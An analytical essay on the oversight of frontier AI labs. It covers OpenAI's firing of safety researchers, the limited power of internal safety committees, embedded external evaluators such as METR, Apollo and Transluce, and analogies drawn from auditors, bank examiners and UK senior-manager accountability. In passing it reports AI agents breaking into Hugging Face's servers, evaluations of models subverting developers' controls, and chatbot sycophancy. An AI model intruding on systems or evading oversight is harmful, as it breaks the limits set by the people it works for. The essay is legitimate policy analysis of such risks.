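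On October 9, OpenAI publicly called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation.

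The three researchers dispute this account and deny leaking confidential information. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak was told only orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while they were doing it. Balesni was seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to human monitors, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

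Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but security-conscious people also use them routinely. OpenAI has good reasons to protect its model designs, and it may have evidence it can't publish without revealing them. But a company can also enforce a genuine rule selectively against people who have become inconvenient. It would help to know what the written policy said at the time and whether OpenAI had dismissed others for the same conduct.

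The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right, because cautious safety staff will stop talking to outsiders if they don't know which conversations are allowed. In an internal memo meant to reassure staff, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

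The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. None of these bodies has a published right to approve or review the dismissal of safety staff. After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan's directors wanted their risk committee to approve any decision to fire the chief risk officer. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be able to halt a model, but nothing in its published powers prevents the company from dismissing the people who would warn the committee that the model is dangerous.

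SB 53 might not have helped either, because its list of protected disclosures doesn't cover conversations with METR or Redwood. Constantin describes an October 29 letter in which twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13, including whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported in early October that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's job let him see closely how the company turned test results into public statements, so his opinion deserves more weight than that of most unhappy employees. But "broken" doesn't identify a decision that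 someone made against the evidence. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced in July that he was leaving, days before the Hugging Face breach. Losing several senior people in one year weakens a safety unit whatever their reasons, because their successors need time to gain the same standing.

### Do these units decide, or only advise?

Safety units may give advice that doesn't change what executives do. Or they may change decisions in ways outsiders never see, as when a bank's model validator talks a trading desk out of using a bad model.

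OpenAI's rules support the first view of the Safety Advisory Group, since leadership appoints the group and makes the final decision. Events in the months before the Hugging Face breach also fit that view. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives answered that slower testing would put the release dates at risk. If that report is accurate, the executives had the power to act on the warning but put the launch schedule first.

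Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a safety body changes decisions. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. It had also delayed others by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter testified before the breach, so the delays weren't a response to it. Kolter reported no pushback, which could mean that executives respect the committee or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept.

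After the breach, OpenAI became more cautious. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days later. In late September, it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

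These decisions delayed OpenAI in a fast race, so they weren't merely symbolic. But a chief executive facing angry lawmakers might have made them even without a safety unit. The researchers who warned about monitoring before the breach achieved much less than those who raised concerns about Astra after it. Public pressure may explain that difference better than any change in the units' formal powers.

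On this evidence, the Safety and Security Committee has influence over when a model is released, while the Safety Advisory Group depends on executives being willing to listen. No comparable evidence shows that either body has forced OpenAI to restrict a model after release. There is even less evidence on Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partly because no court case has made their safety officials testify.

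Routine records would help more than additional testimony. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. They also decide what it learns about their internal disagreements, which are the cases that matter here. Suppose a safety group makes 40 recommendations in a year, of which 36 match what the product team wanted and four ask for a delay. If executives reject all four, the company can still truthfully report that it followed 90% of the group's advice. The useful figure is the number of delay requests it accepted.

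A lab could publish that figure without revealing anything about its models. It could also state who made the final decision in each dispute, and give the reasons a year later, when the technical details are less sensitive. OpenAI must already publish a yearly report under its deal with California, and Not For Private Gain calls for that report to explain when the committee used its powers and what staff it has. A low number of disputes could mislead readers, because a group that expects to lose may stop objecting.

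For deployed models, the time between a safety unit's first request for a restriction and the company imposing it would best show how much power the unit has. If the company usually acts within a day or two, the unit has something close to the authority to stop a deployment, whatever its formal title, but if the model usually stays up until journalists write about it, the unit is only giving advice.

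## Do outside monitors stay independent of the companies they watch?

A safety unit inside a lab can lose an argument without anyone outside hearing about it. A third-party monitor has its own employer and may be free to publish what it finds. But if the company picks and pays the monitor, the monitor could lose its next contract over a harsh report. The strongest evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment with factories in western India.

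### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict on paper. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains that an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and that the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

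Plants could choose lenient auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try different terms. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to the new terms for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

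| | Usual terms | Terms in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a price it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay depends on how well the auditor's readings match the rechecks |

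The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the recheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the recheck readings, a measure of how widely they vary. If the standard deviation for one pollutant is 100 units, an auditor who reports 190 where the recheck finds 240 scores −0.5, and a perfect match scores 0. The researchers then averaged the scores across pollutants. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

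Under the usual terms, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. The new terms cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

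Nine audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that it improved reporting further, although they didn't randomize it.

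They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can cancel out a higher fee by paying a bribe on top of it, unless rechecks make lying risky. Rechecks alone are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency keeps bringing an auditor work. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the measurements. The rechecks didn't have to be frequent to make lying risky. If an auditor invents the readings on ten visits, and each visit has a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance of avoiding a recheck every time is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

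Two features of the setting limit what the result implies for AI. First, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Without that threat, honest auditors would probably have produced more accurate figures without reducing pollution. Second, a pollution reading is easy to check by measuring again. Two teams with the same equipment should get roughly the same number, but they might not agree on whether a chatbot flatters people too much.

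### Examiners who work inside banks

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "ongoing, employee-like access". He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The critic SE Gyges quotes the passage and attacks the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026).

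Resident examiners at the largest US banks have some of the independence that the experiment gave auditors in Gujarat. The bank doesn't choose them and can't send them away, and their salaries don't depend on what they find. The bank can change its main supervisor by switching between a national and a state charter, but doing so is slow and conspicuous. Examiners can demand the bank's records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers.

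Examiners may not use these powers. After the 2008 crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses and softened their findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told the reviewers, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The report relied on interviews, and people explaining a failure tend to blame the culture around them. Still, the New York Fed had commissioned the report and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

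The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding, and they dismissed her in May 2012 after about seven months. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organization ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published parts of them. In the recordings, examiners worry among themselves about a Goldman deal but raise it with the bank very gently.

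The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for her findings. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding why she lost her job. The recordings are better evidence of how the examiners treated the bank than of why she was dismissed. They fit Beim's account of examiners who had strong legal powers but were reluctant to be unpleasant to the bank where they were stationed.

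To limit this kind of familiarity, regulators generally replace the lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. A 2004 law addresses career pressure directly by making senior examiners who leave the government wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. Rotation alone is a less convincing remedy, because Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were filing false reports. If capture really can set in within three weeks, five years also leaves plenty of time for it. But replacing examiners every few months would leave the bank with supervisors who don't understand its business.

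The law also treats bank examiners' findings as confidential, so the public usually learns about them after a failure, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank. Evaluators at AI labs can publish a good deal but, unlike bank examiners, can't order a company to do anything.

### Boeing's deputized employees

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing employees who check designs for the FAA have to represent the agency, but Boeing pays their salaries. Resident bank examiners also represent a regulator, but their salaries come from outside the bank.

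Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A US House committee investigated how the plane had won approval and obtained a survey that Boeing had run among its deputized employees in 2016, during the approval process. Of those who answered, 39% reported perceiving undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey doesn't show that pressure changed a particular decision, but some employees may have kept quiet because they were answering their own employer.

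Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over who does this work and banned companies from interfering with it. In 2024 an expert panel appointed under that law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Deputizing a company's own staff brings in people who know the product well, but it doesn't protect them from retaliation by their managers.

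On-site evaluators, the outside monitors who work inside AI labs, don't have that problem because somebody else employs them. But they lack the legal authority that examiners and deputized engineers have.

### From approval rights to on-site access

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators signed confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results. This removed the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator who wanted more work would still have had to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

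The nonprofit METR was unusually frank about the terms of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone. It still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

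The arrangements changed in the fall, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company can satisfy that pledge in many ways, but Amodei had already made a more specific promise, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access".

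On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access to its internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members also have company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

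A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements at the two labs are clear enough to compare closely.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | First assessment took 11 weeks; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
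| Subject | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | How good OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior are |
| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may still disclose | That redactions took place, and whether its findings depended on them | How redactions and other limits affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

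METR has two projects at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for bad behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. The second project concerns the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, and METR and OpenAI have agreed on it only provisionally.

Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. It will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the lab it evaluates has a strong reason to please that lab. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that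 it isn't for sale, at least for now.

#### Money and staff

Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment for the work. Anthropic did give METR free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used most of them to analyze data. OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, equipment and workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This help is hard to avoid because evaluators can't study a secret model on their own computers.

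Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons to reject someone, but the approval still gives OpenAI some say over who works there. In Gujarat, neither the plant nor the auditor had any say in how they were paired.

Each evaluator's team is also small. METR's first assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on tests, computing and the company's use of AI. Apollo's six-person team could put in about 100 person-weeks over four months if everyone worked full time.

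#### Talking to employees

OpenAI has approved a list of employees who can talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

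The rules at least tell employees which conversations are safe, which OpenAI and the safety researchers it dismissed in the fall still disagree about. But an employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored is unlikely to want those managers to hear about the conversation first. The confirmation rule may also slow evaluators down, because the most useful remark in an interview is often one the company would rather not put in writing.

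#### Ending the arrangement

A bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their findings, but as Gyges points out, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots are temporary. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The labs have also shown that they can refuse outside tests altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. An evaluator that knows this has to consider whether a blunt report will end its access. Sending evaluators away after promising them access would also hurt the labs by attracting attention, but only while journalists and lawmakers stay interested.

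One unusual strength of Transluce's agreement is that Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. In Gujarat, honest reports changed the plants' behavior because they reached a regulator with real powers. The committee is the closest equivalent to that regulator in any of these arrangements because it can halt releases.

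### What Anthropic redacted

METR published its first results from inside Anthropic on November 5, 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR considered this figure very uncertain and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

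In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers can check little of it. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic told them that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

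That is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one lab doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, which would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the company with the most to lose from the evidence also decided how much of it the public would see, which makes its lack of a veto over the conclusions a weaker safeguard.

METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that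 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference looks tiny, but Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little basis for that objection.

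The headline finding of rapid acceleration was an easier test of METR's independence because it supports an argument Amodei had already made. In September he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that companies should slow down. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. Nobody knows yet what would happen if METR found something Anthropic badly wanted to keep quiet, such as a fault that would delay a profitable model.

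On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked for METR's full, unredacted report. Anthropic refused on December 4. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that commercial secrets could justify not publishing the material, but not withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He gave Anthropic until December 11.

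Byrne's proposal resembles a recheck, in which a second reader could see the same evidence and judge whether METR's conclusions follow from it, without the evidence reaching a competitor. A parliamentary committee would need expert help to do this well, and Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks. Another evaluator under the same confidentiality terms would avoid part of that problem.

### The critics and the replies

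Gyges argued in September, before METR had published anything from its stay, that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The most serious charge concerns personal ties. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside.

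Gyges points out that the free tokens METR receives are worth real money, even if METR would never resell them. METR also received ten million dollars from a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A monitor can therefore refuse a company's fees and still depend on people whose wealth rises with the company's value, though none of this shows that anyone softened a finding.

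Gyges's third complaint is that METR is much smaller than Anthropic. METR had told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This weakness is the easiest to fix. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. More staff would let it cover more of Anthropic's work, though new evaluators may come from the same social circle.

The ties are real, but the evidence fits weak capture better than full capture. A fully captured monitor would be unlikely to disagree over the warning threshold, as METR did, and most of what critics cite comes from METR's own disclosures of its conflicts and restrictions. Gyges has a stronger case in objecting to the comparison with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. Yet Beim's report suggests that replacing METR with a government agency wouldn't by itself remove the social pressure.

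Mowshowitz is less critical of OpenAI. He thinks it chose four good organizations, welcomes that it made the arrangement voluntarily, and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House accord. But he argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees on the facts, stating in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

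Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks employees help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Slack access would help for a similar reason, because evaluators can only request documents they know exist, but they may come across a worry in everyday messages that nobody thought to mention.

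OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for evaluations of this kind and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A cautious start is reasonable for a company with valuable secrets. Transluce's planned second assessment will be a fair test of OpenAI's reply, because the company has agreed in principle that the assessment should have broader and deeper access.

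### How little of this reaches released products

Most of the new work concerns models the public can't use yet. OpenAI said its first assessments would focus on models during training and internal use. METR's project at Anthropic was about the speed of research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists training, evaluations and internal use as its subjects.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good argument for this choice. It points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a model that a lab is already using internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. An evaluator who sees only the finished product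 can't check any of this.

Transluce's work comes closest to the behavior of released models. It will study how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation, and it can publish results only on models that are already public. If Transluce had been doing this work in April 2025, it might have noticed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. But it would have been reviewing tests, so someone at OpenAI would still have had to watch what ChatGPT was telling people that weekend.

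For released products, the most useful outside monitors in recent years had no agreement with the company. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model had their own hospital's records, and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate could see Grok's images in public. Neither needed the company's approval to publish or faced redactions. But both reported only after the product was in wide use, and outsiders can rarely study private chatbot conversations unless the user or the company shares them.

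## Does it help to make one named person answerable?

Outside monitors often find a fault late, so an organization still needs someone inside who must act on it. A committee can fail at this the same way the three lines can, with each member leaving the problem to the others. If ten people hear in a meeting that a chatbot may be misquoting fees and nobody follows up, the minutes will show only that the committee noted the problem.

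The British parliamentary commission that criticized the three lines in 2013 also found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wanted each important responsibility assigned to a named person. SR 11-7's model owner, by contrast, was usually a whole business unit.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Parliament turned the commission's idea into the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

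A bank normally needs a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior post. The bank writes a statement of what that person answers for, and a map of how all the statements fit together, so that a gap in responsibility between two executives is visible before anything goes wrong. The regulators also require the bank to assign certain responsibilities to someone, including, according to the Bank of England, compliance with the rules on outsourcing.

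Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their area effectively and make sure it follows the rules. They may delegate work, but only to suitable people, and they must oversee them. They must also tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. This duty matters most when a bank would rather not hear bad news, because a manager who doesn't report a problem can be held responsible for keeping quiet as well as for the problem itself.

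The regulators can fine a manager or ban one from the industry, but they have to show that the manager failed to do what was reasonable for someone in that job, not just that the outcome was bad.

The PRA applied the idea to models in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Under it, banks should make the most suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework for managing model risk. According to the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, stronger personal accountability should get senior managers and boards more involved.

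The named manager answers for the system of checks, not for each model. Deloitte's *From principle to practice model risk management takes effect* explains that banks had objected to the draft because it seemed to make one person responsible for both the first and second lines. The PRA changed the wording so that a bank may name more than one manager. The managers may delegate tasks but not accountability, and they must attest every year that the bank complies. Splitting the role is sensible in a large bank, though it brings back some of the uncertainty about who is answerable if the managers don't agree on where each one's part ends.

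Under the PRA's *PS6/23*, SS1/23 is also limited to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A small bank with a customer chatbot but no such permission falls outside it, although its senior managers still have their general duties.

### The person responsible for a medicine's safety

Some side effects of medicines, like some faults in AI models, appear only with wide use. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including even one case, and the doctors would probably attribute a single case to something else.

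EU law requires every company licensed to sell a medicine to always have a *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance* (monitoring medicines for harm). This person must live and work in the EU. He or she sets up and maintains the monitoring system and is the regulators' point of contact, day and night.

The law specifies what the person needs in order to do the job. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012), the company must keep a master file on its monitoring system that includes the person's CV and a description of responsibilities showing that he or she has "sufficient authority" over the system to maintain and improve it. The company must also make sure the person has enough theoretical and practical knowledge, and provide help from someone with medical training if the person isn't a doctor.

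A British bank has to write down what its senior manager is responsible for. A drug company also has to keep a file showing that its qualified person has the authority to do the work, and an inspector can ask to see it. The bank with the faulty chatbot could keep a similar file, which might show that the named person receives a weekly sample of the chatbot's answers about fees, is told about the vendor's updates and can block fee questions without asking the head of the product team.

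Even so, the qualified person can't take a medicine off the market alone. The law gives that person influence over the monitoring, but the company and the regulators decide whether to withdraw the medicine. EU law does give a veto to a different qualified person, who must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can release it for sale. Lawmakers gave one employee the power to stop a product in a case where the decision is narrow and the tests are clear. Deciding whether a drug's benefits still outweigh a newly discovered risk is much harder, and looks more like the decisions that arise about a deployed model.

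It's hard to tell how much safer the monitoring role has made medicines, because every company must have one, so there are no companies without it to compare against.

### The TSB migration

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems that it rented from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly for the money it expected to save by moving TSB to a version of its own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the new platform and was going to run it. (The platform wasn't an AI model, but a bank that relies on a vendor's model has a similar problem.)

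Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had written responsibility for the migration and the relationship with SABIS. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt service. He had run SABIS in Spain until he joined TSB, so he knew the supplier unusually well. That experience might have helped him ask hard questions, or it might have made him more willing to trust the supplier's answers.

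SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors with which TSB had no direct contracts. The table is based on the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

| Date | What TSB knew | What the PRA found missing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | The chief risk officer reported that TSB couldn't see the risks in SABIS's service, including its subcontractors. Services that had already moved had suffered faults, some of which testing had missed | A formal reassessment of whether SABIS could do the job |
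| February 2018 | SABIS still hadn't finished its system for managing suppliers | Enough assurance about how SABIS tested and controlled them |
| April 5, 2018 | SABIS wrote that it was confident, though some tests weren't finished | Questions about the letter, and firmer assurance once the tests were done |
| April 17–18, 2018 | Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready | The letter itself, which wasn't in the board's papers |

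TSB had asked SABIS for "comfort" that the platform would meet the agreed service standards. SABIS asked its four most critical subcontractors for confirmation on April 4, and three replied by the next day, leaving little time for new testing. The fourth reply arrived on April 10, while the board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback option with Lloyds. All but one of the confirmations came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca wrote to the board, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

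TSB moved its customers to a new system over the weekend of April 20 to 22. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed, and the bank had practically no way to return to the old system. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve them fully.

According to the PRA, SABIS's letter was partly a statement of good intentions, and a reasonable chief information officer would have investigated before relying on it. Even with contracts that met the outsourcing rules, someone at TSB still had to check what the suppliers were doing. The regulator expected Abarca to ask which tests SABIS had completed, what they had shown and how SABIS knew that its own suppliers were ready, but not to find the faults himself.

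The PRA set the fine at £116,600, 15% of Abarca's yearly income of about £777,000, and cut it to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The same test would be fairly easy to apply to the bank's chatbot. The named executive learns very little if the vendor writes that it is "confident in the quality of the new version", but can act on a report that the new version got 197 of 200 fee questions right, with the three wrong answers attached.

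### Has the regime changed behavior?

In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported that the regime had a positive effect on individual behavior. But they were answering the regulator that enforces the regime, which gave them a reason to answer favorably. A better study would compare misconduct across sectors, since the regime began with banks in 2016 and extended to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. If it works, misconduct should have fallen first in banks. Even that result would be difficult to interpret, because banks were also under the most pressure to reform after the financial crisis.

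Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* cites FCA figures showing 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022. Few fines followed, and Denis O'Connor described the one in the TSB case as "relatively rare". In an earlier case, more relevant to how executives handle unwelcome news, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a senior hire.

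A low count doesn't prove that the regime is weak, because managers who take reasonable steps give regulators nothing to punish. But fines alone can't be much of a deterrent. If an executive who neglects a supplier has a 5% chance of paying a fine like Abarca's, the expected cost is about £4,000, or half a percent of one year's income. Abarca's fine also came five years after the failure. Executives probably worry more about damage to their careers and about a regulator reading their old emails.

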